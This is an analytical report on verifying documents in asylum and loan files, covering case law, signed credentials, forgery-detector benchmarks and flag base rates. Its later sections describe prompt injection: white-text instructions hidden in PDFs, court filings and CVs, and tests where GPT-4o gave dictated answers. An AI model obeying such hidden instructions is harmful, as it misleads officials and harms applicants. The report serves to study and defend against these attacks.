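The European Court of Human Rights set a limit on the applicant's burden in *Singh and Others v. Belgium* (2012), which the Upper Tribunal describes in *QC (verification of documents; Mibanga duty) China* (2021). Belgium had refused a group of Sikhs because it did not accept that they were Afghan. On appeal, they produced emails with attached statements from a representative of the UN refugee agency in India, saying that the agency had registered them as refugees. The authorities gave the statements no weight because such papers are easy to falsify and the applicants had no originals. The Court ruled that Belgium should have checked documents so central to the claim, since a simple enquiry would have settled whether they were authentic and reliable.

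British courts treat this as an exception. In *MJ (Singh v Belgium)* (2013), the Upper Tribunal found that the European ruling did not require it to depart from *Tanveer Ahmed*. In *QC*, it limited the duty to check to documents that are central to the claim, are easy to authenticate, and would leave little doubt about their contents once authenticated. If the Home Office fails in that duty, it can no longer dispute the document's authenticity, but it may still argue that the contents are unreliable.

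The printer's warrant meets the first condition but probably neither of the others. The doctor's letter is much easier to check, because the official can phone the surgery, but a call would confirm only that the doctor wrote it. The applicant in *QC* had a similar letter about a healed collarbone. A doctor found the injury consistent with his account of a beating but noted that it could have had other causes.

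*PJ (Sri Lanka)* (2014), another case that *QC* reviews, gives an example of better evidence. A Sri Lankan lawyer had sent certified copies of court papers, including a warrant for PJ's arrest, but the Home Office refused to rely on them because forged documents were easy to obtain in Sri Lanka. A second lawyer's office then obtained matching copies from the same court. The Court of Appeal found it hard to see how PJ could have placed a false letter from a magistrate in the court's own file, where two lawyers would find it, and sent the case back for a new decision. It did not say that papers from lawyers are always reliable. The important evidence was how the papers reached Britain, which images of them do not show.

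The duty is narrow for practical reasons. The judges in *PJ* noted that enquiries abroad may endanger the applicant or his family, may be impossible locally and often settle nothing. But leaving a document unchecked mostly disadvantages the applicant, who has to prove its reliability and usually has less money and less access to foreign institutions than a government.

### Adding proof when a document is issued

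Some of these problems would disappear if issuers made documents verifiable from the start. A signed credential extends the passport method to other facts. For example, an employer could sign a statement of someone's salary, and a lender could check the signature without telephoning anyone. EU law requires member states to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that can hold a person's official identity data and signed statements such as diplomas and licences.

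For loans and job applications within Europe, this could make many forged payslips and certificates useless. But a manager could still sign a payslip with a false salary for a friend. A bribed clerk's signature is mathematically as valid as an honest clerk's, so an improperly issued document would pass the check and might look more trustworthy than it does now.

Content Credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, attach a signed record to an image or other file, showing, for example, which camera produced it and what edits followed. If the sister's phone had created such a record, the office might have confirmed that the phone took the photograph and that nobody had retouched it. But the phone would have produced the same kind of record for a photograph of a forged warrant. Many services also remove the attached data when someone sends or uploads a picture. A record of the time,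 place or device could also put the sister in danger.

A watermark avoids the problem of lost attachments because it consists of small changes to the image's pixels. *VeriOrigin* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds two patterns to an image when it is issued. One contains a 100-bit message, which could identify the issuer. The other is sensitive to later editing, so a detector can mark the part of the page that someone changed.

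The researchers tested the system on 100 document pages. They watermarked each page, then pasted a forged field into it. The median forged field covered 0.8% of the page. They scored the detector with F1, which is twice the area shared by the regions the detector marked and the forged regions, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 1.

| Image the detector received | F1 for the forged area | Message bits read correctly |
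|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.955 | 100% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 0.319 | 98.5% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 0.210 | 95.6% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.139 | 90.3% |

Compression at quality 90 is mild, but it removed most of the detector's ability to find the forgery. The detector still scored 0.960 on AI-edited photographs at the same setting, so documents seem especially difficult, perhaps because the edits are tiny and the pages mostly blank. The watermark's message survived much better. After one ordinary save, an official could still use it to identify the issuer but could no longer tell reliably from the watermark whether someone had changed the date. In the tests on photographs, the software read every bit of the message from images that already contained a forgery. An official who took a readable message as proof that the whole page was genuine could therefore accept an altered document.

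Even with 98.5% of the bits read correctly, all 100 would be correct on only about 22% of pages if errors fell independently, so an issuer would have to use some bits for error correction and accept a shorter message. Chen and colleagues also shrank every page to 512 by 512 pixels, whereas an A4 scan at 300 dots per inch is about 3,500 pixels high. They compressed, blurred, cropped and resized the document images but did not print and photograph the pages, although a paper warrant would reach an asylum office as a photograph of a printed page.

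### Applicants without verifiable documents

All these methods need the issuer's cooperation and work only for documents made after the issuer adopts them. Nobody can now add a signature to the printer's warrant of 3 May. A court that helps to persecute trade unionists has little reason to make its warrants easy to verify abroad, and a banned union is unlikely to run a signing service. A government could also refuse credentials to its opponents or cancel the ones they have.

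As verifiable documents become common, officials may begin to distrust papers that lack a signature, even those from places where no issuer offers one. The EU's wallet law is meant to prevent a similar problem within the EU by making the wallet voluntary and forbidding services from disadvantaging people who do not use it. That protection does not cover how much weight an asylum official should give to an unsigned foreign warrant.

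Westerling (2022), in *Technology-related Risks to the Right to Asylum*, argues that asylum authorities place too much confidence in digitally acquired data because they regard it as neutral and the applicant's own statements as suspect. Applicants may not know how much weight officials gave a program's output, or how to show that it was wrong, so in practice they have more to prove. Westerling's argument is theoretical, and she does not measure how officials treat digital evidence. Her main examples are dialect recognition, searches of phones and social media, and lie detection, so her argument applies to document checks only by analogy.

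She acknowledges that digital evidence can also make a claim easier to support. For instance, messages from early May between the printer and his sister could show that the family was already talking about the warrant. A valid passport signature is also strong evidence of who issued the passport and that it hasn't been altered. But it would be a mistake to extend that confidence to the truth of the contents, or to treat a missing signature as evidence of forgery. An office could make both mistakes less likely by recording beside each result which of the four questions the check addressed, and whether the issuer offered any document that could have passed it.

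## How forgery detectors work and where they fail

Forgery detectors mainly check whether a document was altered, and sometimes who issued it. A typical detector measures traces that editing or artificial generation tends to leave in an image of a document, then returns a score for the whole image or a map of suspicious areas. An improperly issued certificate has no such traces.

### Traces of an edit

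Someone who changes the month on the printer's warrant with an ordinary image editor has to cover the old word and put new letters in its place. The JPEG rounding errors described earlier may then differ between the patch and the rest of the image. The noise, the faint grain that a camera's sensor and software add to every picture, may differ too, because letters copied from another photograph keep that photograph's grain and newly typed letters have none. The patch may end in an abrupt edge or lack the texture of the surrounding paper. The new letters may be slightly too heavy, too widely spaced or a pixel below the line. If the office has a specimen of the form, software can also check whether each field is in the right place.

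Some detectors look for moiré and other signs of re-photography, which affect the whole picture. Their accuracy can depend heavily on which printers and cameras produced the images. *Deep Learning-based Forgery Attack on Document Images* (2021) cites experiments in which such detectors did much worse when the equipment in the test differed from that in the training data. An asylum office can hardly avoid such differences, because it receives pictures from phones all over the world.

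Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, can also check a document's content for contradictions. *DocShield* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edited baseball card. Its table of statistics looks intact, but it lists the player's batting average as .381, when 135 hits in 480 attempts gives .281. The card also lists his birth year as 1987 and the year he turned professional as 1992, when he would have been five.

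Other supposed contradictions depend on what the model treats as normal. *SEED* (2026) reproduces a sample report from GenText-Forensics, a competition in which software had to detect forged documents and explain its findings. The report lists a 5 a.m. meeting time under "Logical Fraud", partly because it conflicts with standard business practice. That document was a forgery, and the report also mentions misaligned letters. But a banned dockworkers' union might well meet at 5 a.m., before the first shift.

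Some systems combine visual traces with content. Koltsov, Vatolin and colleagues (2026), in *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report*, describe how their third-placed entry worked:

1. An image detector called DTD divides the page into squares of 512 by 512 pixels and gives each pixel a probability of tampering.
2. A program draws numbered boxes around the areas that score above 0.40.
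3. A multimodal model examines each box and discards those it judges harmless.
4. A second multimodal model reads the full text, searches for contradictions that left no visible trace, and writes the report.

When the edge of a square cut a word in half during the first step, DTD often flagged the fragment as tampering. Koltsov and colleagues reduced these false alarms by running the detector four times with the grid in different positions and keeping only the areas flagged every time.

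### What generative editing removes

Compression, noise and edges are much weaker evidence of forgery when a picture has been altered with a generative editing tool. Such a tool redraws part of the picture to fit its surroundings, so there may be no pasted patch to find. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *AIForge-Doc* that the redrawn areas have no obvious compression seams or signs of copying, and that the new pixels are statistically consistent with the original. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Natural Images* that generative editing can remove the sharp boundaries and local irregularities that older document detectors rely on.

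Font errors also become rarer but do not disappear. In their survey of identity documents, Das and colleagues found that image generators repeatedly made typographic mistakes when replacing text in non-Latin scripts. Such mistakes could help expose a forged warrant from the printer's country, at least until the generators improve. However, an official who cannot read the script would probably miss them.

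Generative editing does not correct contradictions in the content unless the forger thinks of them. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a forged form field changes the years 2019/2020 to 2319/2920, which a clerk could reject without any image analysis.

A second family of detectors looks for traces that generators leave, such as regular patterns from enlarging a small internal picture to full size. Developers have trained most of these detectors on photographs of people, objects and landscapes.

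### From photographs to documents

Fu and colleagues tested whether such detectors work equally well on documents. They collected 545 photographs of real documents, including books, receipts and tickets, and 545 ordinary photographs. All the pictures came from cameras, so the two groups differed mainly in subject. The researchers then used image generators to redraw every picture under ten settings, from slight changes to almost complete regeneration, and saved all the results in the same JPEG format.

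They ran six published detectors on both groups, setting each threshold so that the detector passed 95% of genuine images. They also reported the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen generated image higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Scoring images at random gives an AUC of 50%, and ranking every generated image above every genuine one gives 100%.

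| Detector | Generated photographs caught | Generated documents caught | AUC, photographs | AUC, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 14.4% | 19.0% | 69.8% | 68.4% |
| Effort | 2.9% | 5.3% | 55.7% | 40.5% |
| B-Free | 65.3% | 51.5% | 88.1% | 84.2% |
| DDA | 72.7% | 59.4% | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| MIRROR | 56.2% | 49.4% | 81.8% | 78.1% |
| OmniAID | 38.0% | 29.5% | 74.8% | 62.0% |

The AUC fell for all six detectors, by an average of 7.15 points. Effort and OmniAID account for about two-thirds of the total fall, so the average overstates the loss for the better detectors. DRCT and Effort caught slightly more documents than photographs, but too few of either for the increase to have much practical value.

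DDA, the best of the six detectors, caught 95% of the documents when the generator was related to one used in its training, but only 23% of those that another generator had changed slightly. Its overall figure of 59.4% is an average over ten settings that Fu and colleagues chose, and an office would not receive forgeries in those proportions.

Detectors struggle with documents partly because the traces they look for are unevenly spread across the image. Many detectors examine only a square from the middle. Fu and colleagues took 25 overlapping squares from each generated image and compared the highest detector score with the score for the middle square. The average difference was 0.241 for photographs and 0.327 for documents, on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle of a document may be blank paper, which gives a detector little to measure. Using the highest of the 25 scores would catch more forgeries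 but would also give each genuine document 25 chances of a false alarm.

Generators seem to leave clearer traces around the sharp edges of letters. With the threshold again set to pass 95% of genuine images, DDA caught 44.6% of generated documents from areas without text and 63.1% from areas dense with it. Three of the four other detectors also did better on dense text, but OmniAID did not. In an earlier benchmark, TextFake, dense text made detection worse. Fu and colleagues attribute the conflict to TextFake's fixed threshold of 0.5. Scores tend to be lower in dense text for both genuine and generated images, so a fixed threshold misses more forgeries even though the two groups are easier to tell apart. To pass 95% of genuine images, B-Free needed a threshold of 0.779 in areas without text and 0.214 in the densest areas. An office that chose its threshold using full-page contracts could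 therefore get a very different rate of false alarms on one-line certificates.

### What training on documents adds

Fu and colleagues ran a larger test on about 27,000 generated or edited documents and an equal number of genuine ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The best of nine existing detectors averaged 70.2% accuracy. The researchers' own detector, trained on ordinary photographs, averaged 69.5%. Having it examine the area with the densest text instead of the middle of each image raised this to 79.1%, and adding 46,000 photographed documents to its training data raised it to 85.3%.

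Most of the final gain came from edited documents. For one editing model, accuracy rose from 58.9% to 93.5%. On documents generated from written descriptions, training on documents lowered the score by 2 to 7 points for four of the five generators and raised it sharply for the fifth. Even the improved detector reached only about 60% on pictures from one recent Google model.

The worst results were for edited electronic documents that were never printed or photographed. The improved detector scored 65.6% on edits by one model and exactly 50% on edits by another. Several existing detectors did much worse than guessing. One was right on only 8.3% of images, which means it passed most of the fakes and flagged most of the genuine documents. Lenders receive many bank statements and payslips in this electronic form, so a detector that does well on photographed receipts could give them misleading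 results.

### Small edits and default thresholds

Redrawing a whole page leaves traces across much of it, but a forger may need to change only one date. In *DOCFORGE-BENCH*, Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on eight sets of altered receipts, identity cards and other images containing text. They used each detector as published, without further training, because an office often has no labelled forgeries of its own.

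The altered area covered between 0.27% and 4.17% of the pixels, compared with 10% to 30% in the usual tests on photographs. Many detectors ranked altered pixels above genuine ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.76 or more, but had an F1 close to zero when they marked as altered every pixel scoring above the standard threshold of 0.5. For example, if every altered pixel scores 0.3 and every genuine one scores 0.1, the ranking is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 marks no pixels.

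With the best possible threshold, F1 was two to ten times higher. In a few representative cases, Zhao and colleagues chose a new threshold using only ten images from the same set, and this recovered 39% to 55% of the difference. A company that handles thousands of similar receipts could easily do this, but an asylum office is unlikely to have ten warrants from the same court with the forged areas already marked.

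Zhao and colleagues say their eight datasets predate generative editing, although one contains identity cards with AI-swapped faces and AI-replaced text. Wu and colleagues studied the newer kind of forgery by using two commercial AI tools to change one numerical field in each of 4,061 receipts and forms. The change typically covered 0.9% of the image. TruFor, a leading detector for photographs, achieved an AUC of 0.751. A detector trained on DocTamper, the most widely used dataset of altered documents, achieved 0.563, and GPT-4o, a multimodal model from 2024, achieved 0.509.

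TruFor's score of 0.751 is well above chance, so Wu and colleagues exaggerate in its case when they conclude that automated detectors cannot distinguish the AI-forged values. They compare that score with the 0.96 that TruFor's developers reported on ordinary photographs with conventional edits. Both the subject and the editing method differed between the two tests, so the drop does not measure how much harder generative editing is to detect. Fu and colleagues' comparison is better evidence of how documents affect detection because they changed only the subject. The GPT-4o result is weak evidence about the multimodal models of late 2026.

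Simiao Ren, the corresponding author of both *DOCFORGE-BENCH* and *AIForge-Doc*, works at Scam.ai, which develops document-fraud detection products and so has a commercial interest in showing that free detectors fail. Fu and colleagues, who come from Chinese universities and the technology company Baidu, list no connection with Scam.ai and also found that detectors perform poorly on documents.

### Synthetic identity cards

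Das and colleagues found that, under what they call security-oriented operating conditions, the strongest publicly available models accepted more than 25% of synthetic identity cards of a kind they had not seen before. The models did so even though identity cards have fixed layouts and many known specimens, which should make forgeries easier to recognise. They had no special training on the cards, so a commercial system built for a particular country's card might do better.

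In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) is more sceptical about the threat. He tried several publicly available image generators and concluded that they imitate a document's surface appearance but fail to reproduce its structure and forensic features, so the risk may be overestimated. This is most reassuring where an examiner can inspect those features. A bank that accepts a phone photograph cannot, so a convincing surface may be enough. Das and colleagues cite OnlyFake, a site that sold pictures of false passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Some got past the identity checks of major platforms, and the site's operator later pleaded guilty.

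### What human reviewers notice

Human reviewers may not catch what software misses. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 people with five multimodal models on 1,235 receipts, most of them generated by GPT-4o. The people were better at seeing visual flaws in the generated receipts but worse at deciding which receipts were false. Noticing oddities is apparently not enough, because genuine receipts can look odd too. The corresponding author is again at Scam.ai.

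In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested forgeries under conditions closer to office work. They took 47 genuine financial documents belonging to Ren and used AI agents to replace his name, address and account numbers with those of three invented loan applicants. The agents rewrote the text inside the PDF files and kept the original fonts, layout and amounts. Most of the visual traces described above could not appear because nothing was pasted into an image.

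Three people with lending experience each reviewed one applicant's package in the ordinary way, without being told that the documents were false. Only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%) gave a reason that pointed to an actual edit. In all 14 cases the reason was a number that did not match, such as an account number that differed between two parts of the same statement. The editing process had created these mismatches, and the researchers had knowingly left them in.

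| Mismatch in the identifying numbers | Judgements | Judgements that pointed to an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Within the document | 23 | 9 |
| Only between documents | 78 | 5 |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

No reviewer identified an edit from its appearance. In seven judgements on savings statements, reviewers thought the transactions looked cropped or the backgrounds were inconsistent, but the bank's genuine statements look the same. Reviewers suspected three other documents only because of genuine features, including an empty account. Nobody mentioned that the original owner's name was still in the bookmarks of some payslips, which a simple text search could have found.

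The study supports comparing numbers across a package, but it cannot show how well lenders detect fraud. Its three reviewers each earned $25 or $30 for a task advertised as taking one to three hours. Every document was false, so the study does not estimate how often reviewers would wrongly suspect genuine applicants. One reviewer changed 18 answers from "suspicious" to "clear" after reporting a labelling mistake, and the analysis uses the corrected answers. Ren alone decided whether each stated reason pointed to an edit. The paper lists all four authors under Scam.ai and its ethics statement calls them employees, but a note on the first page says that authorship does not imply employment and that some are independent researchers.

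Some practitioners are less worried. In *Expenses fraud: how to spot an AI-generated receipt*, published by the British accountancy body ICAEW, one contributor says they have yet to see a convincing AI-generated receipt. But people can't know how many false receipts they have accepted as real. The contributor's other point, that the real danger is a habit of approving claims without proper checks, fits the loan study better.

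Using a generator to detect its own forgeries does not solve the problem either. Ren and colleagues cite another 2026 paper from their group, *When the Forger Is the Judge*, which reports that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 could not recognise documents it had faked. A model ordinarily keeps no record of the pictures it has made, so it has to examine them like any others.

### Methods with better results

Better training forgeries may help detectors cope with unfamiliar ones. *ForensicHub* (2025) reports that the forgeries in DocTamper are entirely synthetic. Dhouib, Vanier and colleagues (2026) explain why that can be a weakness in *Leveraging Contrastive Learning for a Similarity-Guided Tampered Document Data Generation Pipeline*. Programs that make forgeries by simple rules often pick letters in the wrong font or cut characters in half. A detector trained on these forgeries learns to find mistakes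 that a careful human forger would avoid.

Dhouib and colleagues trained a model to measure how similar two pieces of a page look and used it to make more convincing forgeries. They trained five detectors on these forgeries and, for comparison, on forgeries made by older methods from the same source documents. Detectors trained on the new forgeries performed consistently better across several test sets. Because the source documents and training procedure were the same, the improvement is probably due to the quality of the forgeries. However, the new forgeries imitate conventional edits, so the results do not show that the detectors would recognise edits made with generative AI.

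Zeng and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, trained DocShield to check visual flaws against contradictions in the text. On a set of images it had not trained on, its F1 score was 79.8%, compared with 56.4% for GPT-4o. This is evidence that DocShield can work on unfamiliar images, but these images show shop fronts and street signs, which have little in common with an arrest warrant.

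The GenText-Forensics entry by Koltsov and colleagues supports the idea that reading the text helps. When a multimodal model filtered the areas that DTD had marked, the average F1 rose from 0.706 to 0.740. An ordinary image classifier in the same role lowered it to 0.651. The 500 test images were held out of training but came from the same competition as the training images, so the result does not show how the system would do on forgeries from another source.

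*Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) describes a single detector for many kinds of false image and reports 95.77% accuracy on pictures made by GPT-Image-2. On older sets of altered text images, its average score was 78.7, against 67.4 for DTD. DTD did better on two of those sets, including one of receipts, where it scored 92.1 to DeFakerOne's 81.7. Such broad detectors can do poorly on forged documents. In Fu and colleagues' tests, SICA, another single model designed to cover document forgery along with other kinds of false image, averaged 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

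### What a flag is worth

How much an official should trust a flag depends on how common forgeries are among the documents the office receives. No office knows its true rate, because nobody counts the forgeries that get through, but suppose that 3% of 10,000 documents, or 300, are forged. If the detector performs as DDA did on documents, it catches 59.4% of the forgeries, or about 178, and misses 122. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,700 genuine documents, or 485. Of the 663 flags, 178, or 27%, are correct.

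In general, if a proportion *p* of documents are forged, and the detector catches a proportion *c* of forgeries and wrongly flags a proportion *f* of genuine documents, the proportion of flags that are right is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to three different levels of forgery, again with 10,000 documents.

| Documents forged | Forgeries caught | Forgeries missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
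|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59 | 41 | 495 | 11% |
| 3% | 178 | 122 | 485 | 27% |
| 10% | 594 | 406 | 450 | 57% |

When 3% of files are forged, reducing false alarms would make a detector's flags more reliable than catching more forgeries would. A detector that caught all 300 forgeries would still produce 485 false alarms, so only 38% of its flags would be right. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, while still catching 178 forgeries, would make 65% of its flags right. Raising the detection threshold alone would not achieve this, because the detector would also miss more forgeries.

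The calculation probably overstates the detector's performance. Fu and colleagues set the threshold using genuine images from the same collection as the test, and a court's faded forms could push the false-alarm rate far above 5%. The generators in that test also redrew whole pages, whereas a forger who changes one date leaves much less to detect.

False alarms also accumulate within a case file. If an honest applicant submits ten documents, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the detector has a 40% chance of flagging at least one. In practice the false alarms are unlikely to be independent, because one person often photographs all the papers with the same phone. Some honest applicants would then have several flagged documents and others none. An official who treated several flags as independent signs of fraud would be counting the effect of one bad camera more than once.

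If the detector flagged the printer's warrant and the official knew nothing else about it, the probability of forgery would rise from 3% to 27%. That is a good reason to look more closely, but it is well short of the balance of probabilities, the standard that the tribunal in *Tanveer Ahmed* set for an allegation of forgery. If the detector passed the warrant, the probability would fall to about 1.3%.

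## Files altered to mislead the software that reads them

Some tampering leaves the visible page unchanged and affects only the software that reads the file, whereas a forged warrant is meant to deceive people as well. For example, the letter from the printer's doctor could arrive as a PDF containing an extra, invisible line of text. The doctor would have written the letter, and every visible word would be true. A forgery detector that examines the image of the page would find nothing wrong, but a program that summarises the file might process the invisible line along with the rest.

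### The page and the text behind it

A PDF is essentially a list of drawing commands that set the position, size and colour of characters. A viewer carries out these commands to display the page. A parser, which extracts text for other software, often collects only the characters, including any too small or too faint to see. Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out in *CrackedPDFs* (2026) that this step can discard the evidence that a line was invisible. A program that screens the extracted text can then assess the line only by its wording.

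The printer's warrant is a photograph with no separate text behind the picture. But someone could still turn it into an adversarial example, an input changed slightly and deliberately to make a model give a wrong answer, usually without people noticing. Suppose a forgery detector is a logistic regression whose features are the brightness values of the 262,144 pixels in a 512 by 512 greyscale image. Brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, and the weights' average absolute value is 0.001. Moving every pixel one step in the direction that lowers the score reduces z by 262,144 × 0.001 / 255, or about 1. A score of 0.69 would fall to 0.44, below a threshold of 0.5, though the picture would look the same. Real detectors are more complicated, and whoever makes the changes needs to know the model or one like it. Compression may also undo the changes.

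### Instructions inside the evidence

A hidden instruction is text meant for software to read and people to miss, placed in a file to steer the software's output. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) compares such text to adversarial examples because the document looks unchanged to people but may produce a very different result. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for the wider technique, which also includes visible instructions.

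The three-feature model from the first section could not follow an instruction, because its only inputs are three numbers. An LLM receives the office's prompt and the applicant's documents as one sequence of text and predicts what should follow. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to prioritize the office's wording, but the model learns this only as a tendency and can fail to do it. Case files also contain many commands that belong there and that the model has to treat as facts about the case, such as a warrant ordering the police to arrest someone or a threatening letter telling its recipient to leave town.

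In *Too Easily Fooled* (2025), Guo, Huang and colleagues tested six models on four tiny PDFs, each with one or two questions about sums such as 1 + 2. Some versions began with an instruction to give a particular answer, in black text or in white text on a white background. GPT-4o answered every question correctly without the instruction, but when it was added in white text, the model gave the dictated answer every time, even when that answer was not among the options.

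Three models that reason before answering (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) did much better. In 27 trials with white text, they gave 25 correct answers and twice chose none of the options. But when the line was black, DeepSeek-R1 chose the wrong answer the line named whenever that answer was among the options. The white text may never have reached DeepSeek-R1, so its good result with white text is weak evidence that it can resist instructions.

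Guo and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt telling the models to ignore instructions to choose wrong answers, and GPT-4o then answered correctly. The same defence may work less well on a credibility rating, because a model can work out that 1 + 2 is 3 but can't check in the same way whether the police held the printer for nine days.

### Hidden text in court files

Courts have already found hidden instructions in case files. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court in Parauapebas fined two lawyers R$84,200 (about US$16,000) for trying to manipulate AI, according to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*. Their client was suing the farm where he had worked as a machine operator, and his claim contained instructions in white text for any AI to contest it superficially and not challenge its documents. Galileu, an AI tool used in Brazil's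 labour courts, flagged the text and blocked it.

The lawyers said they wanted to protect their client from improper use of AI. Centrum.cz's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI* reports that the bar suspended both, but lifted one suspension after a technical check failed to confirm that the lawyer had worked on the electronic file. Finding hidden text does not establish who put it there, and an asylum office would face the same question if an applicant's adviser had prepared the file.

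Other Brazilian courts have found similar text. In São Paulo state, one lawyer filed standardised petitions with hidden commands to grant free legal aid and urgent relief, according to Sampi's *Fraude com IA em ações judiciais faz Justiça punir advogado em SP* (2026). Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026) reports that the Superior Court of Justice fined a municipality 10% of the value of its case because its appeal contained a hidden command.

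In Connecticut, a man representing himself in a lawsuit hid text in a filing telling any AI model to agree with his motion. The court does not use AI on filings, and 404 Media's *Person hides prompt injection in legal filing* reports that a person working there noticed the text. In August 2026 the judge ordered the man to file on paper from then on. According to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*, the judge treated the attempt itself as misconduct, whether or not it deceived any software. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* quotes his reasoning that a filing's integrity depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote".

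404 Media also gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. According to The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*, ChatGPT ruled against the man. When asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them, but that they were a reason to doubt his good faith. This was a single test, and a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. Still, hidden text could lower an applicant's credibility rating even if the model does not follow it, and the applicant may not know the text is there.

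In a technical note, CIJMG (2026), a body within the courts of the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, calls the judge's caution the most effective barrier to manipulation. The Connecticut case gives this some support. In Parauapebas, however, software flagged the manipulation, and even a cautious judge can overlook white text on a white page.

None of these cases involves asylum or benefits files. This is weak evidence that those files contain no hidden instructions, because they are usually confidential and an office that does not look for hidden text is unlikely to find it.

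### How common hidden text is in job applications

Job applications allow a better estimate of how often people hide text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 CVs held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company where one of them works. Of these, 83,277 came from its applicant-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025, and the other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems between July 2019 and December 2025.

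The main detector first looks for text a reader would probably not see. An LLM then classifies that text as attempted manipulation or an accident. The detector flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1% of the total.

Instructions such as "hire me" appeared in only 9.5% of the flagged CVs in the first collection and 4.3% in the second. That is roughly 140 CVs, or 7 in every 10,000 examined. The other flagged CVs hid professional content, most often lists of skills, which could improve a candidate's score in a keyword search. In the printer's file, the equivalent would be an invisible paragraph that repeated his story with the dates from the registration form. A consistency checker might count it in his favour, although the official would not see it.

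Zhang and colleagues built a second detector, in which a multimodal model compares a picture of each page with the extracted text. They ran both detectors on 62,029 CVs and checked some of the results by hand.

| CVs flagged by | Number | Checked | Hidden manipulation confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Main detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
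| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these checks they estimate that 86.1% of the main detector's flags are right, compared with 92.7% for the second. They call the 1% figure a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed some cases. But about one flag in seven was wrong, which would make the true figure lower. The check for missed cases found none in 100 CVs that both detectors had passed. With a sample that small, the true rate among such CVs could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean more missed cases than the detectors found.

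Three published prompt-injection detectors did badly on a set of 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text. One detector caught 7 of the 100 and another caught 5. The third caught 87 but also flagged nearly all the harmless CVs. These detectors classify text by its wording, and a hidden list of programming languages is worded like any other list of skills. The study has no data on hiring outcomes, so it cannot show whether hidden text helped anyone.

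### Rereading the page

One defence is to convert the page to an image, extract the visible text with optical character recognition, and compare it with the parser's text. Words that appear only in the parser's version are probably hidden from a human reader.

Murray's detector, PhantomLint, saves time by making this comparison only for passages that resemble known instructions to an LLM. It found the instructions in all 26 of his test documents, which used a range of hiding methods, and in all 113 real documents with hidden instructions. However, he had found most of the real documents by searching the web for phrases like those the detector looks for, so the result is weak evidence that it would detect instructions with unfamiliar wording. PhantomLint would also miss hidden text that doesn't resemble an instruction, such as an invisible paragraph about the printer's arrest.

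PhantomLint checked 3,257 conference papers on a laptop, took an average of 68 seconds per paper, and raised three false alarms (about 0.09%). The false alarms occurred because character recognition failed on non-English letters in two papers and on very small type in the third. An asylum office could expect more false alarms because its files contain foreign names and documents in many scripts.

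Thienpreecha and Subramanian built a more controlled test from 29,322 PDFs, a third of which contained hidden instructions. Their best detector uses both the extracted text and the PDF's drawing commands. On 2,919 test files, it caught 971 of the 973 with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of the other 1,946. Half of those 1,946 were harmless variants, each matched to a file with an instruction so that a detector could not succeed just by recognising how the researchers had made the files. The reported accuracy on the matched pairs implies that all 78 false alarms were on these variants, a rate of 8%.

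The detector did worse on methods of hiding text that were not in its training data. With one of them, it scored the altered file higher than the harmless one in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The test files were synthetic single-page documents, and none were scans.

Scans could cause many false alarms because they often contain invisible text for innocent reasons. Scanning software commonly stores the recognised words behind the picture to make the document searchable. If it misread the warrant's date as 8 May and a fresh reading gives 3 May, the comparison will report a hidden "8". Accessible documents may also contain image descriptions for blind readers, which some parsers extract. None of these studies measured false alarms on either kind of file, but Zhang and colleagues found related errors. Their main detector flagged decorative lettering and watermark fragments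 left by conversion programs, and their second detector sometimes labelled visible text as hidden.

The price of the second detector is a minor obstacle. It cost 1.3 cents and took 25 seconds per CV, compared with 0.01 cents and 1.35 seconds for the main detector. But it sometimes timed out on documents of more than 20 pages, and the printer's transcript is 41 pages long.

An office could instead discard the parser's text and give the LLM only the fresh reading. When Guo and colleagues gave the models screenshots of two of their PDFs, none of the models detected the white text. The office can remove hidden text this way without accusing anyone, but any errors in the fresh reading enter the file, where they may look like discrepancies in the applicant's account. Visible instructions also remain, and a busy official may miss one in small print late in a long document.

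### Adapting to known criteria

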